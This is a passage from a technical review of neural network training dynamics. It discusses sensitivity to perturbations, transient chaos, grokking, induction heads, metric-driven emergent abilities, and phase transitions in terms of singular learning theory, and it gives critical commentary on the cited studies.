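Pretrained image classifiers were mostly stable when fine-tuned on a new task, as one might expect of networks that have already been through early training. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, even at the first step.

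In language models, by contrast, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a family of models with public checkpoints, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The most pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. One of these was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The same checkpoint also had the best QNLI accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% against 84% for the least pretrained one, so its instability was not a sign of a worse model. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned an OLMo model with about a billion parameters on mathematical word problems.

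Kwok and colleagues speculate that this happens because long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data. Whatever the cause, a network's stability can change depending on what it trains on next.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment during pretraining. They trained a language model of 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps, disturbed checkpoints by about one part in 100,000, and continued training the disturbed and original copies on the same batches. Disturbing the checkpoint at step 2,000 changed the model's most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 further steps. In a test with 200 multiple-choice questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. No answers changed when the disturbance came at step 4,000. In two further runs with different seeds, the checkpoints they selected as most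 sensitive were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so sensitivity also occurred after the opening steps.

The learning rate may explain much of this. Across ten checkpoints of the first run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates were after 200 steps, compared with 0.64 for the score that Liu and colleagues designed to predict sensitivity. Restarting the schedule, as Frankle and colleagues did for image classifiers, would help show whether the model itself had become more stable by step 4,000 or was just taking smaller steps.

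Liu and colleagues also disturbed AdamW's running averages of past gradients without changing the weights. This had about as large an effect as disturbing the weights. As with the edge of stability, how training continues depends on more than the parameters in a checkpoint.

### What "chaotic" means

Both Kwok and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who named the chaos effect, describe early training as chaotic. In the study of dynamical systems, the word has a stricter meaning. Its best-known ingredient is that small differences grow exponentially, at a rate given by the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between two runs at step $t$, the exponent is

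$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\lVert\delta_0\rVert\to0}\,\frac1t\ln\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}.$$

An exponent of 0.1 means that a tiny difference doubles about every seven steps. If the exponent is zero, differences grow more slowly than exponentially or not at all, and if it is negative, they shrink toward zero.

Training runs end, so researchers can't take the limit $t\to\infty$ and instead compute a finite-time Lyapunov exponent over a fixed number of steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains the distinction. Phase transitions pose a similar problem, because their strict definition requires an infinitely large system. A training run can at most show transient chaos, in which differences grow exponentially for a while and then stop growing.

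Exponential growth of small differences is not sufficient for chaos. On the one-parameter loss $-\tfrac12x^2$, gradient descent multiplies the gap between two runs by $1+\eta$ at every step, but both runs move downhill predictably. A chaotic system has to stay within a bounded region, so that it keeps stretching small differences and folding the paths back on themselves. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, 2022) lists all the formal conditions but uses "chaotic" to mean only sensitivity to initial conditions, because that is what matters for training.

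They also connect this sensitivity to the Hessian. One step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference along an eigenvector by the same factor as in the calculation of the $2/\eta$ limit. The difference therefore grows if the eigenvalue is above $2/\eta$ or below zero. In their small networks, almost no eigenvalues exceeded $2/\eta$ for most of training, so the growth came from negative curvature, as on the ridge.

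When Herrmann and colleagues removed the part of each update that lay along directions of negative curvature, the networks stopped improving at a much lower accuracy. They conclude that training needs local chaos. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it also prevents the network from lowering its loss by moving in those directions, which alone could explain the lost accuracy.

### Lyapunov exponents measured during training

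Herrmann and colleagues computed finite-time exponents from the start of training. The exponents began above zero and fell towards it, which they interpret as a change from chaotic to slower divergence. But part of the fall comes from dividing by elapsed time. Suppose differences grow by a factor of $e^{10}$ in the first 100 steps and then stop growing. The exponent is 0.1 at step 100 and 0.01 at step 1,000, and keeps falling smoothly until the run ends. Such a curve can show that the fast growth came early, but not when it stopped. Their direct measurements of distance are more informative. Networks that started close together kept moving apart after accuracy had levelled off, at a roughly steady pace with some random wandering.

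In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) found that the learning rate largely determined whether the distance between slightly different copies of a network grew exponentially. They trained an 83-parameter network to classify iris flowers with full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, copies with slightly different starting weights drifted apart irregularly but not exponentially. When the disturbance came after 4,000 steps instead, the distance mostly stayed flat or shrank slowly. At a learning rate of 1, most runs had an early exponential phase, with an average exponent of about 0.33. This average somewhat overstates growth across all runs because it excludes the approximately 10% without a clear exponential fit.

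They also trained a larger network on handwritten digits and disturbed fewer and fewer of its weights. At intermediate learning rates, the exponential phase became clearer as the initial difference shrank. One would expect this if the growth is real, because a smaller difference has further to grow before it reaches its maximum.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured the same effect over a range of learning rates. At a rate of 10, differences grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was 0.68, enough to multiply a difference by roughly 700 million over those steps. As the learning rate rose from 1 to 10, the share of starting points with exponential growth went from almost none to almost all, and the network reached 90% test accuracy soonest at about 7.5.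 This transition to chaos occurs as the learning rate varies between runs, so it doesn't show when a change happens within a run. In their follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the researchers reduced each training step to a single number and could still recover the exponent and the time at which the growth stopped.

Chaos at very small learning rates would be more surprising. In *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024) trained thousands of nine-parameter networks at a rate of 0.00003 and averaged the exponents over more than 700,000 steps. With standard starting weights, the largest exponent was positive in 33% of ReLU networks and 62% of tanh networks. But they counted any positive value, however small. They also modeled training as gradient flow, which can't be chaotic in the strict sense on a fixed loss,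 because the loss always falls and the weights can never return to an earlier point. Mini-batches change the loss during training, which might account for some of the positive values.

### Whether early training meets the standard

Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth during the training of ResNet-20 but found it in neither the distance between the two copies nor the barrier. Taken alone, this result counts against calling the early phase chaotic.

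Their curves complicate that conclusion, because they were almost indistinguishable for disturbances of very different sizes. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, for example, a disturbance of 0.001% at the first step left the copies 39.4 units apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. If every disturbance had grown at the same steady rate, the second distance would have been a thousand times the first. The smaller difference must have grown faster until it caught up with the larger one, and no faster after that.

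A short exponential phase would produce this pattern. At the rate that Jiménez-González and colleagues measured, the distance grows a thousandfold in about ten steps, which is easy to miss on a plot of a 20,000-step run. Their network and learning rate were very different, so this is only a possibility. Recording the distance at each of the first hundred steps could test it.

The ResNet-50 example also shows that copies can diverge without reaching different solutions, since they ended far apart but the barrier between them was zero. In image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, copies that were farther apart tended to have higher barriers between them, but in their fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier height were hardly related. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore wouldn't show that a run had ended in a different valley.

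The stricter meaning of "chaotic" fits a short period near the start of training in some small networks with large learning rates, provided it means transient chaos. For ResNet-20 and language models, the experiments establish sensitivity, which is a weaker property. For example, a ball balanced on a ridge is sensitive because the slightest push decides which valley it rolls into, but its motion is not chaotic.

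*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning* (2025) argues that the boundaries between valleys are far more intricate than a ridge. In a riddled basin, every starting point that leads to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere, so measuring the starting point more precisely never makes the outcome certain. The single-weight experiment is compatible with this but can't confirm it, because rounding errors overwhelm any disturbance below a certain size.

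## Sudden gains in ability, and how the choice of metric affects them

Many claims about transitions in training are based on behaviour. A network fails at a task for a long time, then begins to succeed over a short stretch of training. This evidence is easy to follow, but it depends on how researchers score the task. Some scores can make a steady improvement look like a jump, and averaging over many examples can hide real jumps.

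### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their main example was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to 100% only after nearly a million.

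The published plot has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look steeper than it was. On a linear axis, the rise could fill as much as 90% of the run. The delay before the rise is more striking than how fast it happened.

The delay depends heavily on the settings. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. According to an explainer by Google PAIR, a Google research team, model size and weight decay also have to be right.

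In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in a middle range. A network whose weights start out too large can therefore memorise its examples quickly and generalise only once the weights have shrunk.

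### A circuit that forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. The trained network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ is approximately

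$$\sum_k A_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

where the $A_k$ are positive weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With a single value of $k$, some wrong answer would always reach 0.998. The network used five values, which widens the margin.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the components at these five frequencies, but removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They then used the two deletions to define measures they could compute at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

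The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The circuit therefore formed over thousands of epochs, most of them before the network's answers improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out more generally that behaviour and internal mechanisms need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

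This is good evidence against a sudden reorganisation inside the network, with two qualifications. First, the measures need the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They say they have no way to predict when the drop will come. Second, the role of weight decay is uncertain. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no regularisation. Nanda and colleagues trained for only 40,000 epochs, so weight decay may shorten the delay without being necessary.

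Zhao suggests that grokking may be a move from the lazy regime to the rich one. On this account, the network first fits the training set with its initial kernel, which generalises poorly, and learns better features later. In the two-phase hypothesis for image classifiers, the rich regime comes first.

### Induction heads

The other standard case comes from language models. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head sets how much a token draws on earlier tokens. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and the current token is "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dursley".

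This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". The second attends to tokens whose record matches the current token and copies them. The pair works for any two tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't rely on memorized common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position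 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump there, the only part of the loss curve that was not convex. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head circuit, had no bump and showed little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues tested the connection between induction heads and in-context learning by changing the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. These experiments show that small models undergo an abrupt change with a known mechanism. They also make the same mechanism plausible in large models, where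 the evidence is mainly correlational.

Other tasks produce more than one jump. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned sequences in which each token's probability depended on the token before. They first predicted every token with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and then switched rapidly to using the frequencies of token pairs. The simpler single-token solution appeared to delay the more accurate one based on pairs. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), models that had to infer a task from examples passed through several phases, with a different circuit in each.

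### All-or-nothing scores

Some researchers have claimed that language models show "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these reported jumps come from the choice of metric.

Suppose a task requires an answer of $L$ tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

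$$\text{exact match}\approx p^L.$$

For answers of 20 tokens, a modest improvement per token has a dramatic effect:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look even more sudden. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, a model would probably get none of 100 questions right, and the ability would seem absent.

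Multiple-choice scores have a related problem. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. That share would mean less if most of the tests used those two metrics. Their reanalysis of model outputs is more convincing. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smaller models had above-chance accuracy on exact match. They also created an artificial emergent ability in image networks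 by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

They do not conclude that real jumps are impossible, only that some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis.

### From model size to training time

The original argument compared finished models of different sizes, but the formula $p^L$ also applies during training, because it doesn't matter whether $p$ rises with parameters or with training steps. A plot of exact match against training steps should therefore show a sharp rise even if the network improves steadily. As with model size, the remedy is to score the same outputs with a metric that gives partial credit.

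The premise that $p$ rises smoothly is harder to apply to a single training run. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, which describe how the average loss falls as models grow. Those laws don't imply that one network's accuracy on one task rises smoothly from one training step to the next.

The objection also explains the two cases from 2022 poorly. In modular arithmetic the answer is a single token, so $L=1$ and exact match is the same as per-token accuracy. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, test loss, which has no threshold, also fell suddenly. Olsson and colleagues found the bump in the training loss itself. A different measure, restricted loss, does reveal gradual progress behind a jump, but it measures one circuit, and the network's predictions still improve suddenly.

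### Jumps in continuous measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on training checkpoints. It scored two multiple-choice benchmarks by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option, and by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is a fair reply to the objection about scoring thresholds, but it doesn't show that the improvement is sudden over training time. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a change within a narrow range of loss can take many steps.

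In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, from ten random starts at each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints, as attention heads acquired the patterns needed for copying.

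They then reran the earlier checkpoint with 16 of its heads forced to use the later checkpoint's attention patterns. This recovered most of the gain. The rest of the network was therefore already capable enough, and the attention patterns were limiting performance.

The experiment is strong evidence about the mechanism but somewhat weaker evidence about how abrupt the change was. After the first 512 steps, the checkpoints are at best 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have taken up to that long. The main analysis also uses only one text for each task. Probability, though continuous, is not linear in the model's scores, so it can make steady progress look S-shaped. Between two tokens, the probability of one is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its score minus the other's. If $m$ rises steadily from −10 to 10, the probability goes from 1% to 99% in the middle 46% of that time. This effect can't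 by itself make progress spread over 143,000 steps appear to happen within 1,000.

Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task, which gave them more control. Each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus between sharp drops, and each drop occurred when the network had found the three inputs for one output bit. When they biased the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the plateaus in this task came from the search for those inputs.

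### Variation between random seeds

In the Pythia experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed learned the same ability at very different times. Some of the smallest models never learned the repetition task, while all ten runs of the 160-million-parameter model did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had found a similar split in finished models. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, apart from an abrupt change at the minimum size needed to learn the task. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would still see a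 jump wherever models of neighboring sizes fell into different clusters.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They also appeared in a language model with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time training it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the losses on the correct answers formed two clusters.

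These results count against the view that thresholds in scoring explain every jump, but they also weaken the claim that an ability arrives at a particular model size. They also mean that different runs may improve at different training steps. Averaging the runs doesn't solve this. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 100% at a different step, their average climbs in ten small stages and looks gradual.

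### Jumps hidden in the average loss

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden gains within a single run, because the loss is an average over examples. If a network learned a hundred equally important skills at equal intervals, each of them suddenly, each skill would account for only 1% of the total fall in loss, and the curve would be close to a straight line.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares ordinary BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, with a variant whose training suppressed attention patterns that follow syntax. Ordinary BERT's loss dropped suddenly. Once the variant began its own transition, its validation loss declined smoothly, but its performance on phrases still showed clear jumps. Researchers can find such jumps only if they already know which skill to test.

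Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, search without choosing a skill first. Following each example's own loss is not enough, since one example can depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, therefore also splits each change in loss by direction in parameter space:

1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and keep those along which the average loss falls over the run.
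2. For each example $i$ and direction $b$, estimate how much the movement along $b$ changed the example's loss. To first order this is $\langle b,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$, to which they add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but missed carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column. At best, 51% of the examples in a group involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's groups matched grammatical patterns, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

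Whether these are breakthroughs depends on the definition. For a curve $f$, Kangaslahti and colleagues take the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

which is where the curve bends upwards most. (For a falling loss, the formula as printed marks the end of a drop, not its start.) The breakthrough is hidden if, on average over the group, this step comes after the overall loss has flattened. By this test 35.5% of the POLCA groups had hidden breakthroughs, against none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

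However, the definition sets no minimum for how sharp the bend must be, so even a gradual curve has a point that meets it. A sharp fall along one direction can also coincide with a rise along another, leaving the network's prediction unchanged. The grouping by carrying is impressive evidence that the method finds real skills, but weaker evidence that the network acquires them suddenly. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models.

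### Word statistics in a small language model

In a November 2025 study, Hong and Hong also looked for a transition that the loss doesn't show. They studied a small transformer trained on Shakespeare to write one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they generated text and counted the correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words, calling a word correct if it occurs in the training text.

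Their main statistic was the index of dispersion, the variance of these counts divided by the mean:

$$D=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

For rare, independent events, the counts follow a Poisson distribution and $D=1$. A value below 1 means the counts are more regular than Poisson counts. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the counts and a Poisson distribution, the average length of correct words, and the number of distinct correct and incorrect words.

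Averaged over five seeds, $D$ for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while $D$ for incorrect words did the reverse. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Several of these statistics changed sharply together at epochs 230 to 250, which Hong and Hong counted as a transition. They argue that this agreement between continuous measures answers the objection that sudden gains result from the choice of metric.

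But the values of $D$ for correct and incorrect words would swap even without any reorganisation. Suppose each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. In a window of 21 words, the number of correct words has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so $D$, the variance divided by the mean, is $1-p$. For incorrect words, $D=p$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, $D$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect words. The divergence from a Poisson distribution would also depend only on $p$, so the measures are much less independent than they seem.

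The all-or-nothing problem also applies here, since a word counts as correct only if all its characters fit together. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of one-letter and four-letter words and gets each letter right with probability 0.5. The average correct word then has 1.3 letters, because the model gets few of the long words right. If the probability rises to 0.9, the average rises to 2.3. Smooth progress on letters can therefore produce much of the reported growth in word length.

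A steady rise in $p$ would not explain the sharp cusps, or the brief return of $D$ towards 1 that Hong and Hong saw for correct words at the same epochs. Plotting $1-p$ beside $D$ at every checkpoint would show whether the counts reflect anything beyond a change in the share of correct words.

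## Stricter definitions from statistical physics and singular learning theory

Physicists call a change a phase transition only if they can identify an order parameter and a control parameter and show that the change sharpens as the system grows. A steep accuracy curve or a cusp in a word statistic shows only that something changed quickly. Several proposals for neural networks are meant to meet the stricter standard, and a few do, mostly in models simple enough to solve analytically.

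### Testing grokking at several sizes

Bi and colleagues, who varied the share of the addition table used for training and took the prime $p$ as the system size, follow the physicists' procedure most closely. As an order parameter they use a contrast between the strong and weak components of the network's internal representation on held-out examples, so the test doesn't rely on accuracy. A standard way to compare sizes is the Binder cumulant of the order parameter $m$,

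$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets are averages over many copies of the system. If $m$ scatters around zero in a bell curve, $U$ is 0. If $m$ always equals either $m_0$ or $-m_0$, $U$ is 2/3. Enlarging a magnet pushes $U$ towards 0 on the disordered side and towards 2/3 on the ordered side, so the curves for different sizes cross at the transition. Bi and colleagues looked for such crossings and compared the fluctuations at different sizes. They conclude that the evidence strongly disfavours a smooth crossover, but they leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

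A trained network doesn't come from an equilibrium distribution, so *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) averages over independent training runs instead. It also has to choose which measurement on a network stands for temperature and which for the external field, since there is no agreed correspondence.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats training time as the control parameter and compares models of eight sizes. It measures avalanches, which are bursts of gradient activity whose largest extent grows with model size $N$ as $N^D$. The exponent $D$ rises from below 1 to above 1 around the onset of generalisation. But $D$ could cross 1 smoothly, so showing that the transition sharpens with model size would require fitting $D$ separately to the small and large models and checking whether it rises faster in the large ones.

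### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from Bayesian statistics instead of magnets. It covers models in which different parameters can give identical predictions, as when two neurons swap places. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes how much room the parameters have to move around a solution without raising the loss much. ($\lambda$ is the usual symbol and does not stand for an eigenvalue here.)

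Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it through a volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is now a whole number, 1 in the simplest cases. With one parameter and a loss of $\theta^2$, the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ as long as $|\theta|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$. That is a stretch of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With a loss of $\theta^4$ the stretch has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss at all adds nothing, and $d$ parameters that all have positive curvature give $\lambda=d/2$.

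A small $\lambda$ therefore means that the solution is simple, in the sense that few parameters need to take precise values. The Hessian alone does not determine $\lambda$. For example, the second derivative of $\theta^4$ at $\theta=0$ is zero, as it is for a completely flat loss, but the two losses have different values of $\lambda$.

### Two solutions that swap places

A Bayesian learner gives every $\theta$ a probability rather than choosing a single one. The probability is proportional to $\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL(\theta)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior, $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. This has the same form as the formula for the magnet, with $nL$ in place of energy divided by temperature.

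Parameters whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above a minimum get little weight. The total weight of a region around a minimum $\theta^*$ is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this weight is the region's free energy,

$$F_n\approx nL(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n+c,$$

and the learner favours the region where it is lowest. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, fit matters more and more as data accumulate.

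Suppose solution A is simple but inaccurate, with $L=0.10$ and $\lambda=2$, and solution B is complex but accurate, with $L=0.05$ and $\lambda=10$. Ignoring the constants, their free energies are:

| Examples | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 51.1 | A |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 119.1 | A |
| 1,200 | 134.2 | 130.9 | B |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 176.0 | B |

They swap places at about 1,124 examples. The odds are $e$ to the power of the difference, so they go from about 190 to 1 in favor of A at 1,000 examples to about 27 to 1 in favor of B at 1,200.

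This comes close to meeting the physicist's requirements. The share of probability in each region is the order parameter, and $n$ is the control parameter. The swap also sharpens as the difference in complexity grows. In the example, $n$ has to rise by about 10% for the odds to shift from 10 to 1 in favor of A to 10 to 1 in favor of B. If the difference in $\lambda$ were 80 instead of 8, the swap would come at about 15,400 examples, and the same shift in odds would need a rise of less than 1%. Larger networks can have larger differences in $\lambda$. The weak point is that the argument applies a formula that holds as $n$ goes to infinity to a swap that happens at a finite $n$.

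### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a very small network. It receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct all six:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,W^\top Wx+b).$$

Each of the six inputs has its own column of $W$, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 5-gon represents five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.06874 and $\lambda=7$. The 6-gon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and $\lambda=8.5$. Its $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher because three more parameters (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its entry in $b$) have to take exact values, and each of the three adds 1/2.

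The first two terms of the free energy give a swap at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include the constants, which differ between the two regions, and predict a swap at about 600. To test this, they drew samples from the Bayesian posterior, using ten datasets at each value of $n$, and sorted the samples by number of corners. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, which is good agreement for a formula that is exact only in the limit of large $n$. Below 400 examples, the samples became hard to classify.

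That is a Bayesian transition, in which the preferred solution changes as the amount of data $n$ grows. In an ordinary training run, $n$ stays fixed and the parameters change. Chen and colleagues call it a dynamical transition when a run stays for a while near one critical point (a place where the gradient is zero) and later near another, with no other critical point in between.

To look for these, they trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon because this makes transitions easier to see. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose with each drop. Some runs went from variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the Bayesian posterior favours the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. The two solutions may be too far apart, or a high barrier may separate them.

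Chen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of transition therefore need not be connected. They propose a weaker link, that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian one between the same two solutions. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. There is also less reason to call the dynamical transitions phase transitions in the physical sense, because only time varies during a run and the training experiments used one size of network.

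### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list the solutions of a language model as one can list polygons, but it is possible to estimate $\lambda$ at each checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues start a noisy random walk at the checkpoint $\theta_t$, with a weak pull that keeps it nearby, and record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]-L(\theta_t)\big).$$

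A larger $\beta$ means less noise. For a loss of $\theta^2$, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives the correct value of 1/2. A loss of $\theta^4$ gives 1/4.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on text and divided the run into stages at the points where the curve of $\hat\lambda$ levelled off. During the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict each token from the one before it. It then learned common sequences of three or four tokens, up to step 6,500. The heads that record the previous token grew stronger between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the final stage. They could identify these stages from $\hat\lambda$ without knowing the finished circuit, whereas computing the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues requires that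 knowledge.

The stage boundaries are points where $\hat\lambda$ holds nearly steady, rather than jumps. Each stage is a long period of change between two such points, so the method gives little information about how abrupt the change is. Hoogland and colleagues also accept points where $\hat\lambda$ only comes close to levelling off, and they measure its slope against the logarithm of time, so the choice of time axis can affect which points count as boundaries.

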